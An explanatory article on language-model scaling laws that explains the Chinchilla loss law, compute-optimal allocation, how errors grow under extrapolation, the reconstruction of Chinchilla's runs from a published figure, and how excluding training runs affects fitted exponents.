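# How Excluding Training Runs Changes Scaling-Law Extrapolations

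## Scaling laws and the predictions drawn from them

In machine learning, a scaling law is a formula that relates a model's performance to its size, the amount of training data and the amount of computation used to train it. Researchers derive the formula by training many small models and fitting a curve to the results. They then extend the curve well beyond those results to estimate how a far larger model would perform before anyone pays to train it. The estimate therefore depends on which small models the researchers included in the fit.

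The best-known scaling laws concern language models. A language model takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or a fragment of one. Its N parameters are its adjustable values. A training run is one complete training of one model. Software feeds the model D tokens of text in batches and, after each batch, shifts the parameters slightly to make the tokens that actually came next more probable. The loss L, measured at the end of the run, is the average negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the true next token, so lower is better. A loss of 2.0 in natural logarithms corresponds to a typical probability of about 13.5 percent for the right token.

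Compute, C, is the number of floating-point operations (FLOP) in the training run. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) gave the approximation that most later work uses, C ≈ 6ND, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. For each token, running the model forward takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition, and working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more.

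If parameters and tokens grow in proportion, compute grows with the square of model size, which makes small runs attractive. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Small-Scale Experiments* that a single run at one billion parameters takes as much compute as 64 runs at 134 million, or 65,536 runs at 4 million. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) note in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* that a laboratory often knows its compute budget in advance and can usually train its largest model only once. It therefore has to choose the number of parameters (N) and tokens (D) beforehand, with small runs as its main evidence.

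### The Chinchilla loss law

Hoffmann and colleagues, working at DeepMind, trained over 400 language models with 70 million to over 16 billion parameters, on 5 to 500 billion tokens. They described the losses with one equation, which the field calls the Chinchilla loss law after the large model they went on to build:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the loss that remains at any scale. Text is not fully predictable, so even an ideal predictor would have some loss, which E should represent. A/N^α is the added loss from using a finite model, since even a perfectly trained network with N parameters falls short of the ideal predictor. B/D^β is the added loss from finite training on a finite sample of text. A and B set the size of these two terms, and the exponents α and β set how quickly they shrink as N and D grow. With α = 0.35, for example, doubling the number of parameters cuts the model-size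 term by about 21 percent.

*Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) recovered part of the data from a published plot and estimated E = 1.817, A = 482, α = 0.348, B = 2,085 and β = 0.366. For a model with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens, these values give a loss of about 1.97. The floor E accounts for 1.82 of it, and the two penalties for roughly 0.08 each. Further scaling could therefore lower the loss by at most about 0.16, while the standard error on E alone is 0.03.

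### The compute-optimal split

Suppose a laboratory has a fixed budget C. It can train a large model on few tokens or a small model on many, and the compute-optimal split is the choice of N and D with the lowest loss. The loss law gives it in closed form. The constraint C = 6ND means that D = C/(6N), and substituting this leaves a function of N alone:

L(N) = E + A·N^(−α) + B·(6/C)^β·N^β

The second term falls as N grows. The third rises, since more parameters at the same cost mean fewer tokens. The minimum lies where the derivative is zero:

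−αA·N^(−α−1) + βB·(6/C)^β·N^(β−1) = 0

Multiplying by N and writing D back in gives the balance condition:

αA/N^α = βB/D^β

Each side is the rate at which the loss falls for a proportional increase in one resource. At the best split, as *Skaling* (2026) also notes, one percent more parameters and one percent more data have the same effect on the loss. If the effects differed, moving compute from the weaker resource to the stronger would lower the loss at no cost. Replacing D by C/(6N) once more and solving for N gives the optimum:

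N* = (αA/(βB))^(1/(α+β)) · (C/6)^(β/(α+β))

The matching number of tokens is D* = C/(6N*), which grows as C^(α/(α+β)). The power of C in the first formula, a = β/(α+β), is the allocation exponent. When β is smaller than α, the data penalty shrinks relatively slowly, so a growing budget has to go disproportionately to tokens and a falls below one half. Only equal values of α and β make a exactly one half and keep the tokens-per-parameter ratio D/N the same at every budget. E does not appear in the formula, but an error in E can still distort the exponents during fitting.

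With the values from Besiroglu and colleagues and a budget of 5.76×10^23 FLOP, the formula gives about 72 billion parameters and 1.3 trillion tokens, or 18 tokens per parameter.

### Three ways of estimating it

Hoffmann and colleagues estimated the optimal split by three methods, which later papers call Approaches 1, 2 and 3.

In Approach 1, the team fixed a set of model sizes, from 70 million to over 10 billion parameters, and trained each size four times, for lengths that spanned a factor of 16. They smoothed the loss curves and found the model with the lowest loss at each of 1,500 levels of compute. A power law fitted to the sizes of these models gave a = 0.50.

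Approach 2 fixes the compute. The team trained models of many sizes at each of nine budgets between 6×10^18 and 3×10^21 FLOP, with the budget and model size determining the number of training tokens. At each budget, loss plotted against model size gives a fixed-compute curve (an IsoFLOP curve in the papers), which is lowest at the best size. The team fitted a parabola to each curve on a logarithmic size axis and a power law through the minima, which gave a = 0.49. According to *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2* (Czech, Xu and colleagues, 2026), this approach is probably the most widely adopted of the three, with users including Meta, DeepSeek and Microsoft. It is appealing because it needs only quadratic and straight-line fits, though the parabola approximates the true curve.

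Approach 3 fits the whole loss law to all the final losses at once, choosing the values of E, A, B, α and β that bring the predicted losses closest to the observed ones. It gives the full loss surface as well as the exponent a. With it, Hoffmann and colleagues obtained a = 0.46 and a best size of 40 billion parameters for a budget of 5.76×10^23 FLOP, compared with 67 billion from Approach 1. Much of that gap arose because the optimiser stopped too early. The refit by Besiroglu and colleagues gives a = 0.51, in line with the other two approaches.

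### Kaplan and Chinchilla

The Chinchilla results overturned earlier advice. Kaplan and colleagues had fitted power laws to models of up to 1.5 billion parameters and concluded that, as compute C increases, the optimal model size grows as C^0.73 and the amount of training data only as C^0.27. By their estimate, a laboratory with ten times the compute should make its model about five times larger and only about double its data. Developers scaled their models in a similar way. GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, and DeepMind's Gopher, with 280 billion, both trained on about 300 billion tokens.

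Hoffmann and colleagues found instead that model size and training data should grow in equal proportion, so with ten times the compute, each should be a little over three times as large. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*, Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025) call the resulting rule of thumb of about 20 tokens per parameter an influential heuristic. Lourie and colleagues attribute the disagreement to choices of method, such as how to count parameters and how carefully to tune small models.

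DeepMind tested the new advice directly by training Chinchilla with the same compute budget as Gopher but with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens. Chinchilla scored 67.6 percent on MMLU, a broad exam-style benchmark, against 60.0 percent for Gopher. At 10^21 FLOP, too, a model of the size Hoffmann and colleagues recommended did better than one of the size Kaplan's analysis recommended. These results are good evidence that models like Gopher were too large for their compute budgets, but much weaker evidence about the exact exponent relating the best model size to compute. Hoffmann and colleagues acknowledged that they had only two comparable runs at large scale, and two runs at one budget cannot show how the best size changes with the budget.

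### Why extrapolation magnifies small errors

The exponent matters because it carries the optimum from budgets with data to budgets without any. Suppose the runs pin down the best model size N₀ at a budget C₀ in the middle of the data. At another budget C the best size is

N* = N₀ · (C/C₀)^a

Taking logarithms to base 10 turns this into log N* = log N₀ + a·log(C/C₀), so any error in a is multiplied by log(C/C₀).

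Suppose the fitted exponent is off by 0.05 and the forecast is five orders of magnitude from the middle of the data. The base-10 logarithm of N* is then off by 0.25, which makes the model 1.78 times too large or too small. The number of tokens is off by the same factor in the opposite direction, so the ratio of tokens to parameters is off by a factor of 3.2. If the correct ratio is 20, the forecast gives about 6 or 63. At one order of magnitude from the middle of the data, the same error changes the model size by only 12 percent, which is easy to miss on a plot.

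The table applies the four published exponents to a budget that grows 100,000-fold. That is a realistic distance to extrapolate, since the budgets in Approach 2 centre on about 10^20 FLOP and training Meta's Llama 3 405B took 3.8×10^25 FLOP.

| Source of the exponent | a | Growth in model size | Growth in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kaplan and colleagues | 0.73 | 4,500 times | 22 times |
| Hoffmann and colleagues, Approach 1 | 0.50 | 320 times | 320 times |
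| Hoffmann and colleagues, Approach 2 | 0.49 | 280 times | 350 times |
| Hoffmann and colleagues, Approach 3 | 0.46 | 200 times | 500 times |

A wrong split wastes less compute than these factors suggest, because the loss is nearly flat around its minimum. Czech and colleagues measure the waste as deadweight compute loss, which is the budget minus the smaller budget that would reach the same loss with the right split. Under the loss law with the values from Besiroglu and colleagues, a model 1.78 times too large wastes about 11 percent of the compute. Using the published Llama 3 data, Czech and colleagues found that Approach 2 recommended about 60 percent more tokens at 3.8×10^25 FLOP than a direct fit of the loss law. They estimated that this would waste 6.5 percent of the budget, or roughly $1.4 million, with a 90 percent interval of $412,000 to $2.9 million.

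Forecasts of the loss itself have the same weakness. Zhao and Ren (2026), in *Foundations of the Scaling Law*, point out that uncertainty in the exponent widens the forecast in proportion to the logarithmic distance from the small runs, even when the floor E is known. Lourie and colleagues show where the error enters. With a known floor, fitting a power law amounts to drawing a straight line on logarithmic axes, and the forecast is a weighted sum of the measured points. For K points at log-scales u₁ to u_K with mean ū, the weight of point j in a forecast at u is

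h_j = 1/K + (u − ū)(u_j − ū) / S

where S is the sum of the squared distances from the mean. This weight is the point's leverage.

With four runs spaced one order of magnitude apart and a forecast five orders from their centre, the weights on the runs, from smallest to largest, are −1.25, −0.25, 0.75 and 1.75. If the largest run is 1 percent too high, the forecast rises by 1.75 percent. If the smallest is 1 percent too high, the line becomes steeper and the forecast drops by 1.25 percent. A 1 percent error in either middle run changes the forecast by less than 1 percent. The forecast depends mostly on the runs at the ends of the range, so dropping one of them matters far more than dropping one from the middle.

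In practice the loss floor, E, is not known either. Lourie and colleagues fitted the loss law to separate samples of 128 runs, on models of 4 to 34 million parameters. The fits agreed near the data but diverged further from it, because their estimates of E varied widely. The same study extrapolated successfully over about one order of magnitude, so the problem depends on how far the fit is extrapolated.

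A wrong formula can distort an extrapolation more than a slightly wrong exponent. In *Skaling*, the Chinchilla law and a rival law, fitted to the same runs, diverge one order of magnitude beyond the data. At 2×10^25 FLOP, the Chinchilla law gives about 380 tokens per parameter and the rival gives 20 to 40. The choice of runs also matters. *Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation* (Kricheli, Reid and colleagues, 2026) shows that the coefficients A and B are almost impossible to tell apart when all the runs share one tokens-per-parameter ratio.

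An outlier is a run whose loss is far from the value predicted from the other runs. The bootstrap refits the curve many times, each time on a new set of runs drawn at random with replacement from the original set, and uses the spread of the results as a measure of uncertainty. A confidence interval is a range calculated by a procedure that would capture the true value in a stated share of repeated experiments, such as 80 percent.

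Besiroglu and colleagues used 4,000 bootstrap samples and found a standard error of 0.018 for a, which makes the 80 percent interval about 0.05 wide. Over five orders of magnitude of compute, that interval alone lets the optimal model size vary by a factor of about 1.3 in either direction. The interval reflects only the scatter among the runs in the fit and assumes that the loss law has the right form. It does not include the uncertainty from the decision to exclude runs, because excluded runs appear in none of the bootstrap samples.

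## Recovering the runs behind a published fit

A run can also be missing from a fit because the analyst never had it. Hoffmann and colleagues did not release the individual results of their 400-odd runs. Outside researchers generally work from 245 runs that Besiroglu and colleagues at the research organisation Epoch AI read off one figure in the paper and published. Any reanalysis based on this dataset therefore lacks roughly two fifths of the original runs.

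### What the missing runs could change

The effect of the missing runs depends on why they are missing. If they are a random selection, fitting the remaining runs gives the same estimates on average, but with larger standard errors. Standard errors are inversely proportional to the square root of the number of runs, so going from 240 runs to 400 would reduce the standard error of the allocation exponent a from 0.018 to about 0.014.

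If the gaps depend only on model size or training length, the fit is still right on average, provided the loss law has the correct form. If the law is only approximate, the fitted constants depend on which sizes and lengths the runs cover. Hoffmann and colleagues saw a sign of this in their data, where very small models gave different projections from larger ones. The worst gaps are those that depend on the loss itself, for instance if the team plotted only runs that had trained well, because they would bias the fit whether or not the law has the correct form.

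The surviving runs do not look like a perfectly random selection. According to *Practical Scaling Laws* (2026), they cover models of 57 million to 16.2 billion parameters and training lengths of 245 million to 318 billion tokens. Hoffmann and colleagues described runs of 5 to 500 billion tokens, and their smallest listed model has 44 million parameters. The longest runs and the smallest model therefore seem to be missing, while some surviving runs are about one-twentieth the length of the shortest run Hoffmann and colleagues described. The gap at the top is small, about 0.2 orders of magnitude in tokens compared with the 3.1 that the data cover, but runs at the end of the range have the most leverage on the fit.

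Besiroglu and colleagues allowed for the missing runs by assuming that theirs were a "generic or random subset" of the full set. They then tested whether the published constants could be the best fit to the full set. Let μ be the published values of log A, log B, log E, α and β, and let ν be the values refitted to 240 runs. (The team had left out five runs with unusually high loss.) If the published values were the best fit, the statistic

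(μ − ν)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (μ − ν)

should follow a chi-squared distribution with five degrees of freedom. Σ is the covariance matrix of the refitted constants, which the team estimated with the bootstrap. In the first version of their paper, the probability of a gap as large as the observed one was below 10^−60.

If the subset is random, this test is cautious, because the subset and the full set share runs and their fits should differ by less than Σ implies. With 240 runs out of 400, the variance of the difference is 40 percent of Σ. A tiny probability is evidence against the assumptions taken together, but it does not identify which one is wrong. The published fit could be poor, the subset could be unrepresentative, or the points could be wrong. Besiroglu and colleagues raised the possibility that Hoffmann's team had plotted the data incorrectly. Hoffmann's team later confirmed the optimiser fault, which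 explains the bad fit but does not show that the 245 runs represent the rest.

### Reading runs from a figure

The figure is a scatter plot with one dot per run. The horizontal axis shows training compute, the vertical axis shows model size, and each dot's colour shows the loss. The file stores the plot as vector graphics, with exact coordinates instead of pixels. Besiroglu and colleagues converted it to SVG, a text-based vector format, and wrote code to collect the position and fill colour of every dot.

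A point's position in the figure gives C and N, and the number of tokens is then D = C/(6N). If the estimate of N is too high, D will be too low, and vice versa. The factor of 6 is approximate. Hoffmann and colleagues compared 6ND with a detailed count of operations for six model sizes and found that the detailed count ranged from 1 percent below 6ND to 10 percent above it. If the figure plots the detailed count, the recovered token numbers are up to 10 percent too high for some models.

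The loss is the least precise of the three readings. The colour scale runs logarithmically from 2.00 to 5.00 in 256 steps, so neighbouring colours are about 0.36 percent apart, or 0.007 at a loss of 2 and 0.018 at a loss of 5. Besiroglu and colleagues estimate that the readings are accurate to about 0.01. An error of that size is not negligible compared with a model-size penalty of roughly 0.08 for a 70-billion-parameter model, but rounding errors go in both directions and largely cancel over 240 runs.

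An error in calibrating an axis moves all the dots together, so it does not cancel out. Calibration means finding the rule that turns a position on the page into a value, which takes at least two positions with known values. The model-size axis has labels but no tick marks, so Besiroglu and colleagues assumed that the vertical centre of each label marked its value and estimated where those centres were.

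### Jones's recalibration

Derek Jones, who blogs about software engineering data at The Shape of Code, repeated the extraction in *Chinchilla Scaling: A replication using the pdf* (2024), reading the coordinates directly from the original file. His compute values agreed with those of Besiroglu and colleagues to five decimal places, but his model sizes differed by about 10 percent.

Jones calibrated the axis using the top of the plot, at 100 billion parameters, and a dashed line at 40 billion. Besiroglu and colleagues had used label positions that were inconsistent with these points, so Jones replaced them and refitted the loss law. The table gives the constants before and after, with bootstrap standard errors in brackets.

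| Constant | Direct fit, original axis | Direct fit, Jones's axis | Bootstrap, original axis | Bootstrap, Jones's axis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 514.0 | 548.5 | 482.01 (124.58) | 370.16 (148.31) |
| B | 2,115.2 | 2,113.2 | 2,085.43 (1,293.23) | 2,398.85 (1,151.75) |
| E | 1.82 | 1.82 | 1.82 (0.03) | 1.80 (0.03) |
| α | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.35 (0.02) | 0.33 (0.02) |
| β | 0.37 | 0.37 | 0.37 (0.02) | 0.37 (0.02) |

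The changes are small compared with the standard errors. In the bootstrap columns, a rises from about 0.51 to 0.53. The coefficient A rises in the direct fit and falls in the bootstrap, which suggests that the data constrain it too weakly for the recalibration to have a clear effect.

The original axis was probably right. A dashed line in the figure marks the best model size for Gopher's compute budget, which Hoffmann and colleagues had rounded to 40 billion parameters in the text. After Jones published his post, Besiroglu told him that the line might lie at 39.5 or 39.6 billion. Jones checked the neighbouring panel, which also has a model-size axis, and placed the line at 39.554 billion. He said the difference from 40 billion was enough to account for the 10 percent gap. The four other label positions that Besiroglu and colleagues used imply the same value.

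The list of trained models gives another check. On the original axis, the smallest and largest models in the data have 57 million and 16.2 billion parameters, and both sizes are on the list. On Jones's axis they would have about 63 million and 16.5 billion, but the list has no model with 63 million parameters and none larger than 16.2 billion.

A 1.1 percent mistake in one reference value became an error of about 9 percent for the smallest models because the two reference points were only 0.4 orders of magnitude apart. The smallest model is 3.2 orders below the top of the plot, and extending the line that far multiplied the error in the logarithm by about eight. Scaling-law forecasts magnify errors in closely spaced runs in the same way.

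### An independent reading of a second figure

*Automated High-Precision Extraction and Forensic Verification of Data-Bearing Vector Figures* (Sun and Xiao, 2026) describes software that automatically extracts data from vector figures. The software reads the drawing instructions, finds the axis labels, fits linear and logarithmic scales to them, and keeps the better fit. It then redraws the recovered data and compares the new drawing instructions with the originals. On a published plot of the cosmic microwave background, the recovered values matched the public data to about one part in a billion.

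Sun and Xiao found that calibration usually limits accuracy to three or four significant figures. Converting a file to SVG, as Besiroglu and colleagues did, discards ten to fourteen bits of each coordinate but leaves about 28, or roughly eight significant figures. The conversion therefore affects accuracy far less than the placement of the labels does.

For the Chinchilla study, they extracted the data from the figure of fixed-compute curves rather than from the scatter plot. The figure shows 115 runs, with loss on the vertical axis and colour for compute. Loss can therefore be read from each point's position, and colour only has to distinguish a handful of compute budgets. Refitting the loss law to these runs gave a ≈ 0.50 with a confidence interval about 0.045 wide. This is close to the result of Besiroglu and colleagues, and the interval is more than forty times as wide as the published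 one.

This rules out the colour scale and inaccurate tracing as the reason for the wide interval. The two widths are not strictly comparable, because Sun and Xiao followed the original paper's resampling procedure and Besiroglu and colleagues used their own. An accurate reading also cannot recover runs that the figure leaves out, and the second figure contains fewer than half as many runs as the first.

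### Three ways to count parameters

Even a perfect reading of the figure leaves it unclear what N means. Hoffmann and colleagues listed 50 model sizes with the dimensions of each network. When Schaeffer and colleagues recalculated the sizes from those dimensions, the results did not match the list.

The models are transformers, the standard design for language models. A transformer has an embedding table, which turns each token into a vector, and a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention part, which combines information from different tokens, and a feed-forward part, which processes each token separately. The usual parameter count is

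N ≈ V·d + n·(4·d·k·h + 2·d·f)

where V is the number of distinct tokens, d is the length of the vectors, n is the number of layers, k is the size of each attention head, h is the number of heads and f is the width of the feed-forward part. This count was lower than the listed one for all 50 models, by 7.4 percent on average and by up to 15.2 percent. Replacing the 4 with a 5 reproduced 44 of the 50 listed sizes. That left three possible readings of N: the listed sizes, the usual formula and the adjusted formula.

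The 15.2 percent comes from a copying error. Schaeffer and colleagues give 20 layers for the model with 1,266 million parameters, while the original list gives 22. With 22 layers, the gap is 7.3 percent. Their dimensions for the other five models the adjusted formula failed to match also differ from the original list. With the original dimensions, the adjusted formula matches all 50 sizes to within a fraction of a percent, and the usual formula is never more than about 8 percent too low.

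Schaeffer and colleagues refitted the loss law with each of the three counts, using code from Besiroglu and colleagues. None of the five constants changed significantly, and the best ratio of tokens to parameters stayed near 20. For each tenfold increase in compute, the ratio fell by 0.57 with the usual formula, 1.05 with the adjusted formula and 1.25 with the listed sizes. Over a 100,000-fold increase in compute, the ratio would fall by about 3 to 6 tokens per parameter. The uncertainty is too large to tell which slope is right.

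### Distorting the counts on purpose

To find out how wrong the counts could be before the results changed, Schaeffer and colleagues distorted them in four ways and refitted the law each time.

They first multiplied every count by the same constant c, from 0.001 to 1,000. Because A/(cN)^α equals (A·c^(−α))/N^α, the fit can cancel the constant by changing A to A·c^α, which leaves α unchanged. The ratio of tokens to parameters shifts by a factor of about 1/c at every budget, so its trend stays flat. The fit failed only for the two smallest constants. The choice among the three readings made so little difference for the same reason, because the usual formula is too low by a similar percentage for most models.

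Random noise also left the trend roughly flat. It widened the confidence intervals, lowered α and raised the ratio. At the highest noise levels the fit could barely determine A and α, but at those levels a typical count was wrong by a factor of more than 20.

Adding a constant to every count did more damage. The constants ranged from about 4 million to 40 million parameters, positive and negative, and the smallest model has 42 million. On logarithmic axes, the slope of N + c against N is

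d log(N + c) / d log N = N/(N + c)

This slope is close to 1 when N is much larger than c and falls well below 1 when the two are similar. With c = 40 million, it is 0.51 for the smallest model and 0.998 for a model with 16 billion parameters. The size penalty still falls with exponent α in the true N, so its apparent exponent in N + c is α·(N + c)/N. With α = 0.35, that is about 0.68 for the smallest model and 0.35 for the largest. No single exponent matches both, so the fitted value lies between them.

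Across the range of constants, the fitted α went from 0.199 to 0.481 and E from 1.565 to 1.897. The best ratio scales as C^((α−β)/(α+β)), so with β = 0.366, the highest α would make it grow by about 37 percent for each tenfold increase in compute, and the lowest would halve it.

Researchers make a similar error in practice when they leave the embedding table out of N. The table holds 16 million parameters in a model with 44 million parameters, but only 165 million in a model with 16 billion. Hoffmann and colleagues counted it. Schaeffer and colleagues cite work by Pearce and Song in which including the embeddings raised the fitted α from 0.135 to 0.366.

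The remaining distortion was a systematic bias, which replaces N with μ·(N/μ)^s, where μ is the geometric mean of the model sizes. When s is below 1, it overstates the sizes of small models and understates those of large ones. The fitted exponent becomes α/s, so the ratio rises with compute when s is below 1 and falls when s is above 1. Jones's axis is a mild distortion of this type, with s ≈ 0.988 around a different centre. On the size term alone, it would raise α from 0.348 to about 0.352, an increase of a fifth of α's standard error.

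Schaeffer and colleagues conclude that the Chinchilla results are robust, and their tests support this for realistic errors in N, as long as the count includes the embeddings. But every refit used the same runs with the same losses, so the tests cannot show whether the ratio would stay near 20 if an analyst restored the 155 or more missing runs or removed some of the 245.

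## Reasons for dropping a run, and what studies have dropped

Researchers usually drop a run from a scaling-law fit for one of six reasons: the run failed or did not converge; it had too little data for the size of the model; the model was too small for the law to hold; the measurement came from early in training; the learning rate, which sets how far the parameters move after each batch, did not suit the model; or the run was far from the compute-optimal split between model size and data. An exclusion rule is a stated criterion for dropping runs, and its effect on the fit depends largely on the information it uses.

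As with missing runs, exclusions that depend only on N, D or C are the safest, and those that depend on the loss are the riskiest. A rule based on the training log, such as dropping runs that a hardware fault cut short, is also fairly safe if the faults are unrelated to how good the model would have been. A cut-off on the loss tends to remove unlucky runs and keep lucky ones. If losses are normally distributed around the true curve with standard deviation σ, dropping every run more than 1σ above the curve removes 16 percent of the runs and lowers the average of the rest by 0.29σ. If the scatter is the same at every scale, this shift lowers the fitted floor E and leaves the exponents unchanged. If small models scatter more than large ones, the cut lowers their average more, and the fitted curve is too flat.

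There is still a case for dropping only runs with unusually high loss. Training faults nearly always raise the loss, so a run far above the curve is more likely to be faulty than one far below it. However, the loss alone is not enough to tell whether a particular run was faulty or unlucky.

### Rules fixed beforehand and decisions made afterwards

An analyst who writes the exclusion rule before seeing any losses cannot choose it for its effect on the result. Someone who has already seen the fit can choose among 64 possible datasets by applying or not applying each of the six reasons, and among more by varying the thresholds. Picking the dataset with the smoothest curve makes the residuals too small and the confidence intervals too narrow.

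A rule fixed in advance can still be biased, because a cut-off on the loss selects lucky runs no matter when the analyst chose it. Dropping a run after seeing the results can also be sound, since a strange loss may lead someone to check the log and find a crash that justifies the exclusion. But the analyst should check the logs of ordinary-looking runs too, or faulty runs that happen to lie on the curve will stay in. Readers can judge a set of exclusions by whether someone who knew only the settings and the training logs could reproduce the list of dropped runs.

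Few papers give enough detail for this test. *(Mis)Fitting* (Li, Kudugunta and Zettlemoyer, 2025) surveyed 51 scaling-law papers and recorded whether each used only a subset of its data. Its table names a subset for five papers, marks 16 as using no subset and 22 as not specifying, and has no applicable entry for the other eight. Only 17 of the 51 provide metric scores or model checkpoints, so outsiders usually cannot restore the missing runs.

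The five papers differ in what they left out:

| Study | What it left out, according to Li and colleagues |
|---|---|
| Henighan and colleagues | The smallest models |
| Hilton and colleagues, on reinforcement learning | Early checkpoints |
| Hoffmann and colleagues | All but the last 15 percent of checkpoints |
| Muennighoff and colleagues | Runs with poor results from excess parameters or repetition |
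| Ivgi and colleagues | Bootstrap solutions outside the middle 95 percent |

The last entry concerns fitted curves, not runs. The survey lists Besiroglu and colleagues as using all 245 recovered runs, but they fitted only 240, so the true number of papers that dropped nothing is probably below 16.

### Failed and unconverged runs

Whether an unconverged run is a problem depends on the law. Henighan, Kaplan and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling*, fitted models of images, video, text and mathematics problems with a law in one variable:

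L(x) = L∞ + (x₀/x)^α

Here x is the model size or the compute, and L∞ is the loss floor. When x is model size, the loss should be measured at convergence, when further training no longer lowers it, because a model that stops early has too high a loss for its size. Henighan and colleagues warn that their largest models had not fully converged, and that deviations of the largest language models from the trend may therefore mean little.

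There is good reason to drop runs that have not converged, but they sit at the top of the range, where they have the most leverage on the fit. Keeping them makes the curve flatten too soon and raises the estimated floor, while dropping them means extrapolating further. Henighan and colleagues relied mainly on the compute version of the scaling law to separate the floor from the rest of the loss, because it does not require convergence. The Chinchilla loss law similarly avoids the problem by including training length as a variable, so a short run is an ordinary data point.

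Divergence, when the loss suddenly climbs during training, is a clearer reason to drop a run. It is visible in the training curve, and the final loss of a diverged run is poor evidence of how model size affects loss. Bias arises when a team treats diverged runs unevenly, for instance by restarting the expensive ones and dropping the cheap ones. A count of failures by model size and learning rate would reveal this.

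### Too little data for the model

Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, trained more than 400 models to study what happens when text runs out and a model has to read the same data repeatedly. Each pass through the data is an epoch. Their law replaces the token count D in the Chinchilla law with an effective amount of data:

D′ = U + U·R*·(1 − e^(−R/R*))

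U is the number of unique tokens, R is the number of repetitions after the first pass, and R* is a fitted constant of about 15.4. The first few repetitions count almost as much as new text. As R grows, D′ approaches U(1 + R*), about 16 times the unique data. A similar formula limits the value of extra parameters.

Under this law the predicted loss can level off but never rise, yet the measured loss did rise in the experiments. With 100 million unique tokens, models with more than 2 billion parameters did worse than models with 200 million to 1 billion. The loss of several models had risen after 200 epochs, then fell again with more epochs. Muennighoff and colleagues removed runs in which extra parameters or epochs had made the loss worse, and fitted the remaining 182, though Li and colleagues give the number as 142. Muennighoff and colleagues argued that nobody needs to predict the rise,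 because a developer can stop training earlier or use a smaller model.

Excluding runs in which repeated data has started to raise the loss is reasonable for a law meant to guide training, but the rule is hard to apply. For some data budgets the team had trained only one model, and it acknowledged that it could not tell whether that model's loss was already rising. The fit therefore probably includes some runs with harmful repetition, which would make repeated data look less valuable than it is before the rise begins.

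The team also fitted a formula that allows the loss to rise, using 296 runs, including those it had excluded earlier. The exclusion rule had removed 114 of these, or 39 percent. The new formula gave a similar best split of compute but overestimated how long repetition would keep helping. Because both the formula and the data changed, this comparison cannot isolate the effect of the exclusions.

*Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues, 2026) refitted the 2023 runs under a more lenient filter that kept everything up to 64 epochs. It used the Chinchilla law, counted repeated tokens as new, and added an overfitting penalty, P·R·N/U, which grows with repetition and with model size relative to the unique data. Some runs had been outliers only because the earlier formula could not describe them. On the runs with repeated data, the law with this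 one-constant penalty explained 94 percent of the variance in loss, compared with 87 percent for the formula with limits on both data and parameters.

The two studies also give opposite advice on how to spend extra compute. Muennighoff and colleagues recommend more epochs, and Lovelace and colleagues recommend larger models. Lovelace and colleagues reproduced the reversal on the same 182 filtered runs, so it does not depend on the dropped runs, even though those included runs in which repetition did harm. They traced it to the constants of the underlying Chinchilla law, which Muennighoff and colleagues had fitted to 54 data points from Hoffmann and colleagues. Those constants explained 71 percent of the variance in the 29 runs without repetition. When the law was refitted to those 29 runs, it explained 99 percent, and the recommendation switched to larger models. The dropped runs may still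 affect how large the recommended model is.

### Models too small for the law

Henighan and colleagues found that image and video models with about 10,000 parameters did worse than the trend. The image models showed no shortfall at 8 by 8 pixels (192 tokens), but did at higher resolutions. An image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 tokens, and the videos had 4,096. The researchers suggested that a tiny model has trouble attending to a sequence about as long as its number of parameters.

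This is a stronger justification than a bend in the curve, because it gives a reason to expect the bend and a quantity, the ratio of parameters to sequence length, for setting a cut-off in advance. The explanation is still a conjecture. The team plot the tiny models beside the fitted curves and call them off-trend, but state no cut-off. The survey by Li and colleagues has the entry "Drop smaller models", which is therefore hard to turn into a rule that others could apply.

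Leaving small models in the fit makes the loss fall too steeply at the small end, which distorts the exponent. Dropping too many shortens the range and increases the uncertainty. If the analyst chose the cut-off because it gave the straightest line, the fitted exponent should shift when the cut-off moves, so fits at several cut-offs help a reader check for this.

Excluding high-loss runs can resemble excluding small ones, because the highest losses come mostly from the smallest models and shortest runs. *Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar* (2026) excludes "a subset of high-loss models" from the Chinchilla data to stop outliers dominating its fit, which has separate terms for network width and depth. Much of the effect is to narrow the range of N and D. Near the threshold, though, chance affects which runs remain. Where the expected loss equals the threshold, the cut-off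 drops half of the runs, and the losses of the rest average 0.8σ below the expected value, where σ is the standard deviation of the noise. A cut-off on N and D would remove much the same region without this bias.

Henighan and colleagues also excluded part of a test, rather than any runs, when they left two types of probability problem out of their main plots. Larger models had a worse loss on these problems than some smaller ones, despite higher accuracy, and the poor loss would have dominated the trends. The team disclosed the exclusion, but it changes every model's loss and removes problems on which scaling appeared to fail.

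### Early checkpoints

Checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved during training, can provide many data points from one run. This is useful when each run is expensive, but a checkpoint at a given token count differs from a finished run of that length. Most teams lower the learning rate as training goes on, and a model usually improves a good deal from the small updates at the end.

The models that Li and colleagues trained show how large the difference is. After a short warm-up, their learning rate followed a cosine curve down to a tenth of its peak. At a fraction x of the way through training it was

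peak × (0.1 + 0.45·(1 + cos πx))

The rate was therefore 98 percent of its peak after the first tenth of training, 91 percent after a fifth and 55 percent at the halfway point. It fell below 15 percent of the peak only in the last 15 percent of training. A rule that keeps only these late checkpoints, such as the one the survey attributes to Hoffmann and colleagues, comes much closer to comparing finished runs.

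Li and colleagues fitted the loss law to two sets of models, their own with 12 million to 1 billion parameters and one from Porian and colleagues with 5 to 901 million. They compared fits to the final checkpoints only, to all checkpoints, and to the checkpoints left after dropping the first 10, 20 or 50 percent of training. All four fits that included intermediate checkpoints were closer to the law published by Hoffmann and colleagues than the fit to final checkpoints was. Across their other analyses, the benefit of including intermediate checkpoints was unreliable and depended on the other choices they made.

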